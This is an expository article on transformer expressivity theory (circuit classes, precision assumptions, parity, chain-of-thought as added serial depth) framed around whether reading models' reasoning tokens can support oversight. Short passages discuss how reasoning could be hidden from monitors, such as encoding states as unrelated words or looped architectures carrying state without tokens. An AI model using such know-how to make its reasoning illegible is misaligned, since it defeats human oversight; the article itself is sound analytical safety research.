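# What transformer expressivity theorems do and do not imply about the need for reasoning tokens

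## Forward passes, written steps and circuit classes

A transformer is the type of neural network that underlies nearly all of today's large language models. Given some text, it predicts the next word or word fragment, and a program runs it repeatedly to build up an answer. Many current models first generate a working text, often a long one, called a chain of thought or reasoning tokens, before answering. Why this helps is partly a mathematical question. Since about 2020, theorists have compared transformers with Boolean circuits, a much older model of computation made of simple logic gates, and have proved limits on what a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute before it writes anything. These results concern expressivity, which is what some setting of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) could compute, whether or not training ever finds that setting.

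These limits have drawn attention outside theory because people hope to oversee AI systems by reading their reasoning tokens. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with about forty authors from AI companies, research institutes and universities, recommends this kind of monitoring, partly because models cannot do sufficiently hard tasks without written steps, it argues. Whether the circuit theorems prove that premise, as they seem to, depends on exactly what they rule out and on what "cannot" means in this claim.

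### How a transformer produces a token

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model), adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, and passes the result through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs one vector per token. The number of layers, *L*, is part of the design and does not change with input length. Companies often keep it secret for their best models; Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* estimates that it is probably around 100.

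A layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network. Attention moves information between positions. It first computes a query, a key and a value vector from the vector at each position. To update position *i*, it takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at each position *j* and divides by the square root of the number of entries in the key. The softmax function then turns these scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values. In models that generate text, *j* runs only over position *i* and the positions before it. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Only attention combines information from different positions, and a single layer can average over a hundred thousand earlier tokens as easily as over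 ten.

A forward pass ends when the model converts the last layer's vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) write this as a recursion in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. If *F* maps a text to its next token, the text grows from *w* to *w* followed by *F*(*w*), then *F* is applied to that longer text, and so on for as many steps as the model takes.

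A new forward pass can use more from earlier passes than the tokens they produced. Later tokens cannot influence earlier positions, so the vectors above the old tokens come out the same in each pass, and in practice the software stores what it needs of them instead of recomputing them. However, layer 5 at the new position can draw only on what layer 4 produced at every earlier position, and not on what layer 5 or any higher layer produced there. Information can therefore move to later tokens and to higher layers, but after *L* steps up it reaches the top, and it can return to the bottom only as a token. Korbak and colleagues describe the same picture, and *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formalizes it by treating a whole run as one large circuit of linked copies of the same network, where each copy takes in the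 prompt and the tokens that all the earlier copies put out.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a written token passes at most 17 bits from one forward pass to the next, whereas the vector it came from holds thousands of numbers. This is still enough to change what the model can do. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that without written steps, the number of layers bounds the number of computations that can happen one after another. With *T* written tokens, the bound rises to *T*, which can grow with the problem while the number of layers cannot. However many tokens a model writes, the longest stretch of computation between two of them is still a single forward pass, so *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) assigns a whole run of a text-reasoning model the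 same unreadable depth as one pass.

All of this holds for ordinary transformers. Some newer designs are looped, meaning they send a token through the same layers several times. MBaert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, argues that certain looped designs can carry stored states from high layers back to low ones with no token in between. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, covers reports that OpenAI's Astra model is looped.

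### Circuits, and eight items to combine

A Boolean circuit passes input bits through gates, each of which computes one output bit from its own inputs. The circuit's size is its number of gates, its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and its fan-in is the largest number of inputs to any gate. Depth matters most here because, with one processor per gate, the running time is proportional to depth, whatever the size.

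Suppose eight ballots are each marked 1 for yes or 0 for no, and we want to know whether more than half are yes. One method keeps a running total, adding one ballot at a time. Each of its seven additions has to wait for the one before, so its depth is 7, counting an addition as one step. Another method adds four pairs of ballots at the same time, then adds the four sums in two pairs, then adds the last two sums. It also performs seven additions, but its depth is 3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same tree when they measure real networks, where combining *n* items two at a time takes a depth of log₂ *n*. A third method uses a single majority gate, which takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 when more than half of them are 1, so its depth is 1.

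With 1,024 ballots the three depths are 1,023, 10 and 1. With about a million they are about a million, 20 and, still, 1.

If the ballots are replaced with eight shuffles of five cards, and the task is to find the final order of the cards, the running method still works at depth 7. The tree also still works at depth 3, because two neighbouring shuffles always combine into a single shuffle and it does not matter which neighbours are combined first. The counting gate does not directly help, because the order of the shuffles matters. For example, if one shuffle swaps the first two cards and another moves the first card to the end, then starting from ABCDE, swap-then-move gives ACDEB and move-then-swap gives CBDEA. The number of times each shuffle occurs therefore does not determine the answer. Theorists call this task the word problem of a group, which here is the group of 120 possible shuffles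 of five cards. It is a clean case of tracking a state through a list of changes, which *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) connects with following characters through a story, analysing chess moves and tracing the execution of code.

A limit on a circuit's depth means little without a limit on its size, because a very shallow circuit can answer any yes-or-no question about *n* bits by working as a lookup table. The circuit has one AND gate for each input whose answer is yes and one OR gate that combines them. This takes at most 256 AND gates for eight ballots, but can take 2³⁰⁰ for 300 ballots, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The classes below therefore allow only polynomial size, meaning the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as *n*² or *n*³.

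### Four classes and what separates them

A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so solving a problem on inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length *n*. A complexity class contains the problems that some family can solve within given bounds as *n* grows. Kolaitis and Sengupta consider only families that a simple procedure can generate from *n*, and the ordering below assumes the same. Every class in this table allows only circuits of polynomial size.

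| Class | Depth at input length *n* | Gates | A problem in the class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AC0 | constant | AND, OR, NOT, with any number of inputs | adding two *n*-digit binary numbers |
| TC0 | constant | the same, and majority gates | whether the number of 1s is odd |
| NC1 | proportional to log *n* | AND, OR, NOT, with at most two inputs | the product of *n* shuffles of five objects |
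| P | no bound beyond the size | whatever an ordinary computer does in polynomial time | the output of a given circuit on given inputs |

Binary addition is in AC0, even though people add by carrying from one digit to the next, which seems to take *n* steps in a row. A carry arrives at a given position exactly when some lower position holds two 1s and every position in between holds at least one. A separate AND gate can check each possible starting point in parallel, and one OR gate can combine the results, so a shallow circuit can compute every carry.

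The TC0 circuit checks whether the number of 1s is odd by counting them. Its first layer of gates tests whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to *n* (a majority gate with some constant inputs can test any such threshold). With five 1s, the tests for one to five succeed, which is three odd-numbered tests and two even-numbered ones. With four 1s, two of each succeed. The number of 1s is odd exactly when more odd-numbered tests than even-numbered tests succeed, and one more threshold test can check this. The number of layers does not depend on *n*.

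For shuffles, the tree from the previous example gives a depth proportional to log *n*, because combining two shuffles of five objects takes a fixed amount of work. The problem in the last row, finding the output of an arbitrary circuit, has no such structure. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order, and nobody has found a much shallower one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a more practical problem of this sort, planning when actions have random outcomes (a Markov decision process).

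Each class in the table contains the one above it. AC0 lies inside TC0 because TC0 has the same gates plus majority gates. TC0 lies inside NC1 because a majority gate with *n* inputs unfolds into two-input gates at a depth proportional to log *n*. NC1 lies inside P because a computer can generate a polynomial-size circuit and evaluate it gate by gate. Only the first inclusion is known to be strict. Furst, Saxe and Sipser showed in 1984 that no AC0 family computes majority. Most theorists believe the other inclusions are strict too, but nobody has proved it. As Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, even whether TC0 equals P is still open, so nobody has ruled out that constant depth with majority gates suffices for everything an ordinary computer does in polynomial time.

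Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that a single transformer forward pass can be computed in TC0. The result assumes log precision, meaning that the number of bits per stored number grows only with the logarithm of the input length. TC0's majority gates suit attention because a weighted average over all positions is a kind of count. If the weights are equal and each value is 0 or 1, the average is the fraction of positions with value 1, and a majority gate tests whether that fraction exceeds one half.

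### What "needing" reasoning tokens can mean

The claim that a task, such as computing the product of a list of permutations, needs reasoning tokens can mean any of four things.

One kind of claim is that no transformer of fixed depth can do a task on long inputs. More precisely, for any number of layers there is an input length beyond which every transformer with that many layers, polynomial width and log precision gets at least one input wrong. Circuit theory can support claims of this kind, but they don't specify the length, and the errors may be limited to very few inputs. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes tasks on which shallow circuits fail on some input from tasks on which they fail on a fixed share of typical inputs. If a task is only of the first kind, a model that writes no steps may still be right almost every time.

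Only an experiment can establish that a particular trained model fails at a particular length when it has to answer without written steps. Neither this failure nor the impossibility result implies the other. Eight shuffles can be multiplied in pairs in three rounds, so a network with a hundred layers has room, at least in principle, to multiply them in one pass, regardless of whether it could do so for a million. A model can also fail to tell odd from even, a task well within TC0, because training did not produce the weights to do it.

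Written steps can also help a model that doesn't strictly need them. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly without written steps and 97 with them benefits from the steps, but can do without them on most of the questions. The gain need not come from extra depth. Li and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which models improved when given only the prompt "let's think step by step", and even when given worked examples with wrong steps. Korbak and colleagues make a related distinction between the necessity of thinking out loud and a mere propensity to do so, and add that it is unclear how much either has contributed to the success of monitoring so far.

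The last claim is that people can follow the steps a model needs. Depth arguments do not establish this. A model could use 120 unrelated English words for the 120 arrangements of five cards, write "banana" where a person would write ACDEB, and carry out the same computation with the same number of tokens. He and colleagues state that none of their theorems requires the chain to be faithful or human-readable. Korbak and colleagues concede this too, but they expect readable steps because models learn from human text before they are trained to reason, and tend to keep using words the way people do.

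Circuit theorems bear directly only on the impossibility claim, and for many tasks only if conjectures about the circuit classes are true. Anyone deciding whether to rely on reading a model's reasoning tokens needs to know what that model fails at, how much the written steps help it, and whether those steps are legible. The following sections examine how well the theorems support claims about these three things.

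## Why a single forward pass is a shallow circuit

The proof that one forward pass lies in TC0 replaces each part of a transformer with a constant-depth circuit. Most later work cites the version in Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022; journal edition 2023). It assumes log precision, meaning that for an input of *n* tokens, every value inside the model has O(log *n*) bits, or at most *c* log₂ *n* for some fixed *c*. For 1,024 tokens and *c* = 2, that is 20 bits. The limit applies to the whole vector at a position, so a vector can hold the indices of a few positions but not a copy of the text. Information about a long input therefore has to stay spread over many positions.

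### One layer in gates

The proof that a single forward pass is a shallow circuit relies mainly on lookup tables. A table for *n* arbitrary bits would be too large, but one for *c* log₂ *n* bits needs only *nᶜ* rows. Merrill and Sabharwal, extending an observation by Hao, Angluin and Frank, build such a table with three levels of gates (NOT, AND and OR). Any function of a few log-sized values therefore has a polynomial-size circuit of depth 3, however complicated its formula is.

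For one attention head in one layer, the circuit works like this:

1. For every pair of positions *i* and *j*, a table takes the two vectors and outputs the exponential of the product of query and key. There are *n*² of these tables, side by side.
2. For every *i*, a summing circuit adds the *n* results, which gives the denominator of the softmax.
3. For every pair, another table divides the score by the denominator and multiplies the value vector at *j* by the result.
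4. For every *i*, a second summing circuit adds the *n* weighted values.

A final table at each position takes the outputs of all the heads and the position's old vector, and computes the rest of the layer, including layer normalization (a rescaling of the vector's entries) and the feed-forward network. The feed-forward network may contain millions of weights, but it handles one position at a time and its size does not change with *n*, so in the proof it is another function of O(log *n*) bits.

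The proof needs majority gates because of the two sums, the only steps that combine *n* numbers at once. The textbook method writes the numbers underneath each other in binary and counts the 1s in every column, which threshold gates can do in constant depth. With 1,000 numbers, each count is at most 1,000 and fits into ten bits. The lowest bits of all the column counts form one number, the next-lowest bits form another, shifted by one place, and so on, so 1,000 numbers become ten with the same total. Another round turns ten into four, then four into three and three into two, and a carry circuit adds the last two. The number of rounds grows slowly with *n*, so running them all would not keep the depth constant. But after two rounds so few numbers remain that, for large *n*, each bit of the final pair depends on fewer than log₂ *n* bits, and a single lookup table can replace all the later rounds.

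Models store numbers in floating point, as significant digits and an exponent. Merrill and Sabharwal shift all *n* numbers to a common scale, add them exactly as long integers, and truncate the total to the available bits. With 20 bits per number, truncation changes the total by at most about 0.4%.

Each layer adds nine levels of gates for its three kinds of table, plus twice the depth *s* of a summing circuit. A model with *L* layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2*s*)*L*, where the 3 is for the table that turns tokens into vectors. For 100 layers this is 903 + 200*s*, regardless of input length. The number of gates grows polynomially with input length, so the whole pass lies in TC0. The simulation works because almost everything in a layer can happen at the same time, which is also why graphics chips can train transformers quickly. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture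 as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, which they call the parallelism tradeoff.

Running the model a fixed number of times, with each run reading the output of the earlier ones, only multiplies the depth by a constant, as He and colleagues show. Taking a vote over many short sampled answers also stays within the bound, because a vote is itself a threshold gate. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the problem of deciding which of two points in a network is connected to a third. If, as is standardly conjectured, TC0 does not contain every problem that a computer can solve with logarithmic memory, then a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than a coin flip on this task.

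### A separate circuit for every length

A transformer uses the same weights on inputs of every length, and in the four classes introduced earlier, a simple procedure generates all the circuits of a family. A family without such a procedure is called non-uniform, and it can solve problems that no algorithm can. For example, suppose we number all computer programs, and the circuit for length *n* ignores its input and outputs 1 if program *n* eventually halts and 0 if it doesn't. Each circuit only outputs a constant, but no algorithm can determine the right constant for every *n*. Non-uniform TC0 contains this version of the halting problem, so placing transformers inside it would not even show that they are limited to computable problems.

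Merrill and Sabharwal therefore also prove that a machine with O(log *n*) bits of memory can print the circuit for inputs of length *n*. The machine uses a few counters to track the current layer, position and table row. It also has to fill in the tables, so the proof requires that the score and feed-forward functions be computable with little memory. Their *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) tightens the result by showing that a machine can answer any question about a single gate in O(log *n*) time.

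Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs, is not in TC0 with this strictest kind of uniformity. Together with the tightened bound, his result implies that a log-precision transformer cannot compute the permanent in one pass on long inputs, and this does not depend on any unproved conjecture. Nobody has proved that the permanent is outside non-uniform TC0.

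Li and colleagues prove non-uniform bounds, which allow a different set of weights for every input length. Their impossibility results therefore hold even for transformers designed specifically for each length.

### More bits per number

Transformers stay in TC0 even without log precision. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) proves this for values whose number of bits grows polynomially with *n*. Lookup tables would be too large at that precision, so the circuit has to compute the arithmetic directly. Hesse, Allender and Barrington proved in 2002 that constant-depth threshold circuits can divide and can multiply *n* numbers together. Chiang approximates the exponentials in the softmax with the series 1 + *r* + *r*²/2 + *r*³/6 + …, cut off after a number of terms proportional to the number of bits. The circuit computes all the terms in parallel and adds them up.

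Sums become harder because the exponents can now lie so far apart that writing the numbers on a common scale would take exponentially many digits. Chiang groups the numbers into blocks of similar magnitude and adds each block exactly. The blocks are far enough apart that only the two largest can affect the rounded total.

Chiang also removes rounding for average-hard attention, a simplified kind of attention that divides its weight equally among all positions tied for the highest score. If the model's weights are fractions and it has no layer normalization, the exact values after *L* layers need a number of bits proportional to *nᴸ*. That is polynomial in *n*, but for a hundred layers it is *n*¹⁰⁰, and Chiang concedes that such precision is far beyond anything practical. His last version makes no assumption about the number of bits. It covers softmax transformers that output a positive number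 for yes and a negative one for no, where the output always stays at least 2^(−*p*(*n*)) away from zero for some polynomial *p*. Any problem that such a transformer solves is in TC0, whatever arithmetic it uses. The earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation, which Merrill and Sabharwal cite as a contrast, relied on infinite precision.

The proofs by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Chiang assume that the model adds *n* numbers exactly and rounds once at the end. Li and colleagues object that, in practice, arithmetic rounds after every addition, so the result depends on the order in which the numbers are added, and the summing circuit described above no longer computes it. They repair the proof for fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. For floating-point numbers with log precision, which are closer to what models use, they leave open whether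 TC0 is still enough.

### Fewer bits, or attention to a single position

With a constant number of bits per number, a forward pass drops from TC0 to AC0. The step that needs proof is again the sum of *n* numbers. Li and colleagues treat the running total as the state of a machine with finitely many states, which updates with each new number. Rounded addition preserves order, so if one total is at least as large as another, it still is after the same number is added to both. Suppose the machine receives the same block of numbers repeatedly. If the first block raises the total, no later block can lower it, and since the total can take only finitely many values, it eventually stops changing. By contrast, a machine that tracks whether it has seen an odd or even number of 1s flips back and forth forever when given a run of 1s. By a classical theorem, machines that can never cycle like this have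 AC0 circuits.

This result depends on rounding after every addition. If the model computed an average exactly and rounded only the outcome, a single bit of precision would be enough to take it outside AC0, because the average of *n* zeros and ones, rounded to the nearest whole number, is a majority vote, which AC0 circuits can't compute. That probably explains why an earlier bound for constant precision, by Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, uses a logic that can count. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a survey by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, lists this earlier bound.

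Theorists also study attention that puts all its weight on the one position with the highest score. Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey credits Hao, Angluin and Frank with the proof that a pass of such a model lies in AC0 even if its numbers are arbitrary fractions. The model cannot count because it never averages. The number of different input vectors is at most *n* times the vocabulary size. With one attention head, each new vector depends only on the old vector and one copied vector, so a layer can at most square the number of possibilities. After a constant number of layers that number is still polynomial, so a label of O(log *n*) bits can stand for each vector, and lookup tables can replace the arithmetic on them. If attention instead divides its weight among tied positions, the model can average again and the bound returns to TC0, which *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are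 Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (Strobl, 2023) proves for uniform families.

| Assumptions about the model | One pass lies in | Does this rule out parity on long inputs? | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention to one position, any fractions | AC0 | yes | Kolaitis and Sengupta |
| Softmax, constant bits, rounding after every addition | AC0 | yes | Li and colleagues |
| Softmax, O(log *n*) bits, fixed-point, rounding after every addition | TC0 | no | Li and colleagues |
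| Softmax, O(log *n*) bits, floating-point, rounding after every addition | open | no | Li and colleagues |
| Softmax, O(log *n*) bits, floating-point, rounding once per sum | TC0 | no | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Softmax, polynomially many bits, rounding once per sum | TC0 | no | Chiang |

### Parity under both assumptions

Parity is the problem of deciding whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. A TC0 circuit can solve it by counting the 1s, but no AC0 circuit family can solve it on long inputs. The proof relies on no conjecture, so a constant-precision transformer needs written reasoning steps to compute parity once the string is long enough.

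With log precision, two layers are enough to compute the parity of *n* bits. Put a marker at position 0 and the bits at positions 1 to *n*, and let the vector at position *i* contain the fraction *i*/*n* and a flag for whether *i* is odd. In the first layer, the last position attends evenly to the bits and receives their average, *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of 1s. In the second layer, it attends to position *k* and copies the flag there, using the score 2*xy* − *y*², where *x* is *k*/*n* and *y* is *i*/*n*. This score equals *x*² − (*x* − *y*)², so it is largest exactly where *i* = *k*. The query contains 2*x* and −1, the key contains *y* and *y*², and their dot product is the score.

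The highest score exceeds its neighbours by only 1/*n*², so the numbers need roughly 2 log₂ *n* bits (log precision), or about 20 for a string of 1,000. With a fixed number of bits, the scores of neighbouring positions eventually round to the same value, and the model can no longer distinguish 500 ones from 501. The construction also assumes that the top-scoring position gets all the attention, but softmax always gives the others a little. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) proves that softmax can reproduce such attention exactly at log precision, provided that the softmax's sharpness may depend on *n*.

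So whether parity "needs" reasoning tokens depends on whether the number of bits per value grows with the logarithm of the input length or stays fixed. Nothing about the task changes. (Whether training finds these weights is a separate question.)

Parity is outside AC0, but it needs little depth at ordinary input lengths. A lookup table with 1,024 rows gives the parity of ten bits. A hundred such tables reduce 1,000 bits to 100, ten more reduce those to ten, and one more gives the answer. With three levels of gates per table, the depth is 9 for a thousand bits and 18 for a million, without majority gates. The AC0 theorem applies when the input length grows without bound while the depth stays fixed.

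### Deployed models fit neither assumption

Li and colleagues note that models usually compute in 16-bit or 32-bit formats, and *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) also includes 8-bit formats. The format doesn't change with input length, so constant precision is closer to practice than Merrill and Sabharwal's assumption. They acknowledge that fixed precision is more restrictive.

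Park and colleagues confirm that rounding creates a limit tied to length. They consider functions for which reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. Transformers in the standard floating-point formats can compute every such function on short inputs but not on long ones, no matter how many layers they have. The proof uses the fact that a total can stop changing when the same number is added repeatedly. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, a total that increases by 1 at a time stops at 256, because the format cannot represent 257 and rounds it to 256. Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order of addition, so an attention layer in these formats can detect some of the order of its inputs without any position information, which is impossible in exact arithmetic.

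A 16-bit model may still be able to count. The depth of Li and colleagues' AC0 circuit depends on how many values a number can take, and a 16-bit format has 65,536 bit patterns. Their "constant" depth could therefore be far larger than log₂ *n* for any text anyone will ever give a model, and even two-input gates can count at a depth proportional to log *n*. Hardware also adds somewhat differently from how the proof assumes. Chips often keep the running total in 32 bits, where counting by ones doesn't stall until 16,777,216, and they add many partial sums in parallel. Li and colleagues mention such tree-shaped sums in a footnote and leave them for later work. A model can also split a count across the thousands of entries in its vectors, with each entry counting a different stretch of the text.

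Log precision is enough for this kind of counting, but it understates how many bits the vectors hold. A vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits holds 65,536 bits, while log₂ of a million tokens is about 20. To cover that vector, the multiple *c* has to be about 3,300, and the lookup tables in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof would need a million to the power of 3,300 rows. Much smaller circuits can do the multiplications and additions that a layer performs, so these numbers do not undermine the containment. But the polynomial size bound that comes from the proof restricts very little at a million tokens.

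Other modelling choices also matter. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that the way layer normalization is modelled can drastically change what a transformer computes. Svete and colleagues find that when blank tokens pad the input, width and the choice between softmax and average-hard attention make no difference within broad limits. Also under padding, only precision separates AC0 from TC0 for a fixed number of layers.

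### Problems inside the class

An upper bound such as TC0 can only rule problems out. If a problem lies outside the class, no transformer that meets the bound's assumptions solves it exactly on all long inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that some such problems are hard even to approximate.

Membership in TC0 does not show that some transformer can solve a problem, such as multiplying two *n*-bit numbers, in one pass, still less that a trained one will. TC0 allows any polynomial number of gates, such as *n*³ or *n*¹⁰, whereas attention compares *n*² pairs of positions per layer. Svete and colleagues regard this quadratic limit as the reason most such containments are loose. Li and colleagues get an exact match, with TC0 at log precision and AC0 at constant precision, but only by letting the width of the vectors grow polynomially with *n*. Padding the input with polynomially many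 blank tokens has the same effect.

Merrill and Sabharwal give a partial answer for ordinary widths. They construct a transformer with 2*d* layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth *d*, provided that the prompt describes the circuit gate by gate. Two layers handle each level of the circuit. In the first, every token that names an input to a gate retrieves the value already computed for that input. In the second, the gate's own token averages the retrieved values and compares the average with the gate's threshold. The transformer can therefore carry out any TC0 procedure described in its input. They do not establish whether it could do the same from its weights alone.

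The bound also covers only answers that the model gives directly. A model that conditions on its own previous output falls outside the formal setup.

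## What written steps add to a transformer's power

A model that writes *T* tokens before its answer runs *T* + 1 forward passes one after another. If a single pass is a circuit of depth *d*, the whole run is a circuit of depth up to (*T* + 1)*d*. With *d* = 1,000 and *T* = 500, the depth is up to 501,000. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this total depth the effective depth in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*.

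A model can use this depth only if one token per pass is enough to carry a computation forward. To show that it is, theorists choose a transformer's weights by hand so that it carries out a known procedure and writes down one step per pass.

### The remainder of 22 on division by 3

The number 22 is 10110 in binary. Reading the digits from left to right, we double the number so far and add each new digit. We can update the remainder on division by 3 in the same way, subtracting 3 whenever the result is 3 or more.

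| Digit read | Number so far | Old remainder doubled, plus digit | Remainder written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 11 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 |
| 0 | 22 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1 |

The written chain is 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, and its last entry is the answer. The procedure only needs to store one of three values at a time. It is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol. Here the table has six rows, one for each combination of three states and two digits. The sets of strings that finite automata can recognize are called the regular languages.

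To write the next state, a transformer needs the current state, which is the last token it wrote, and the next unread digit. The digit is harder to find, because the model has to count the states it has written and match that count to a position in the prompt. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) does this with averages. Its construction puts a marker with value 1 in front of the prompt, gives every other token the value 0, and has each prompt position average the values before it. The third digit has the marker and two digits before it, so its average is 1/3. Each written token averages only over the marker and the earlier written tokens. The construction writes the starting state 0 first, so when the chain reads 0, 1, 2 and the model needs the third digit, the latest token has the marker and two written tokens before it, and its average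 is also 1/3.

The model now has to attend to the digit whose fraction equals its own. Merrill and Sabharwal do this with what they call a layer-norm hash, which turns each fraction *x* into the vector (*x*, 1, −*x*, −1) and lets layer normalization scale it to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the fractions are equal and smaller otherwise, so the right digit gets the highest score. Multiplying the fractions directly would not work, because the product is always largest for the first digit, whose fraction is 1. After attention finds the digit, the feed-forward network looks up state 2 and digit 1 in the six-row table, and the model writes 2.

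Around position 1,000, neighbouring digits have almost parallel position vectors, and the correct one scores higher by only about 5 × 10⁻¹³. Telling them apart takes around 40 bits, which log precision allows but 16-bit and 32-bit formats do not. This weakness comes from the construction, not from chains in general, since a model can also use position vectors that lie further apart.

A working chain shows only that written steps are sufficient for a task, and this task doesn't need them. The powers of 2 leave the remainders 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on when divided by 3, and a remainder of 2 has the same effect as −1. So if we count the 1s in the places worth 1, 4, 16 and so on, and subtract the number of 1s in the places worth 2, 8, 32 and so on, the result has the same remainder as the original number. In 10110 the first count is 2 and the second is 1, which leaves 1. Threshold gates can count,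 so TC0 circuits can compute the remainder in constant depth for numbers of any length.

Writing out steps may still help. Li and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 7, another task in TC0. Some models learned to predict every partial sum but never read the sums back. With few layers, these models did well up to a moderate input length, but models that wrote out the sums and read them back did much better, especially on long inputs.

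### One token per step of a Turing machine

A finite automaton's only memory is its state. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, also has tapes, which are rows of cells that each hold one symbol. Each tape has a head that reads a cell, can overwrite it, and then moves one cell left or right. A Turing machine can compute in polynomial time anything an ordinary program can.

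Copying out the whole tape after every step would make the chain very long. Merrill and Sabharwal instead let the model write only what changed, namely the new state, the symbols written and the directions the heads moved. A given machine has finitely many such combinations, so a fixed vocabulary can have one token for each. The tape is never written out, so the model has to reconstruct the one cell it needs. As Kolaitis and Sengupta summarize it, the model adds up the head's past moves to get its position, finds the most recent step when the head was there, and copies the symbol written then.

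Suppose the head starts at cell 0, writes A and moves right, writes B and moves right, then writes C and moves left. The moves add up to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the head is now at cell 1. The last step at cell 1 was the second, which wrote B, so the cell contains B. If the head had never been there, the cell would be blank, except on the input tape, where the model would look up the symbol in the prompt. Averaging the moves over the written tokens gives their sum divided by the current position. The layer-norm hash ignores a common divisor, so the model can compare head positions that it computed at different points in the text. An extra term in the attention score favours later steps over earlier ones.

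Simulating a machine that runs for *t* steps therefore takes *t* written tokens, plus the tokens of its output. Merrill and Sabharwal assume average-hard attention and log precision, meaning precision logarithmic in the combined length of the prompt and the chain. They also assume that a position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself, and that a layer can normalize a chosen part of its vector rather than the whole vector, which they call a slight generalization of standard practice. The result does not seem to depend on average-hard attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof by Jiang, Hahn, Zetzsche and Lin that softmax transformers with log precision can also simulate any Turing machine if the chain can be as long as needed.

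### Chain length as a resource

How much a chain adds depends on how its length grows with the length *n* of the input.

If the number of written tokens grows only with log *n*, the model stays in the same complexity class as a single pass, which is AC0 at constant precision and TC0 at log precision. Li and colleagues prove this with a circuit that checks every possible chain in parallel. For each chain, a block of gates tests whether the model would have written each token after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of two give 1,024 possible chains, and in general the number of chains is polynomial in *n*, so the circuit stays within the polynomial size that these classes allow.

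With a realistic vocabulary, that polynomial is enormous. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a chain of log₂ *n* tokens, the circuit needs about *n*¹⁷ copies of the network. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a chain of ten, that is about 10⁵⁰ copies. So the theorem does not show that a model of fixed size gains nothing from writing ten tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal, who prove a slightly weaker bound for such short chains, know of no concrete reasoning problem where a logarithmic number of steps would help.

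On an input of length *n*, a transformer that writes a chain of order *n* tokens can recognize every regular language and solve any other problem that a Turing machine finishes in time proportional to *n*. If TC0 and NC1 differ, as is conjectured, this is strictly more than a single pass can do, because one regular language requires deciding whether a series of shuffles returns five cards to their original order. With order *n*² tokens, a model can search a directed graph step by step and decide whether one node can be reached from another. Merrill and Sabharwal think fewer tokens may be enough.

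The power that written steps add also has proven limits. On an input of *n* tokens, a Turing machine can imitate a model that writes *t* tokens in roughly *n*² + *t*² steps, leaving out logarithmic factors, because there are *n* + *t* positions and each looks back at no more than *n* + *t* others. It can also do this with memory of order *t* + log *n*, by storing only the written tokens and recomputing every pass from scratch. The time limit implies that chains whose length is proportional to *n* cannot recognize all context-free languages, which describe nested structures such as matched brackets, unless some algorithm parses them in about quadratic time, and the best known algorithms are slower than that.

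When a transformer can write polynomially many tokens, the upper and lower bounds coincide, because the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial. Such transformers solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal believe this was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class, but they remark that running a large model that many times would probably take too much computation.

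### Circuits, arithmetic and dynamic programming

In the construction by Li and colleagues, each token in the chain records the value of a circuit gate instead of a machine step. Suppose a circuit has two inputs, gate 3 negates input 1, and gate 4 is the AND of input 2 and gate 3. For the inputs 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for gate 3 and then 1 for gate 4. The position vector at each place in the text gives the type of the next gate and the positions of its inputs. Attention fetches the input values, and the feed-forward network combines them. In this way, a chain of length *T* can evaluate any circuit with *T* gates, however deep.

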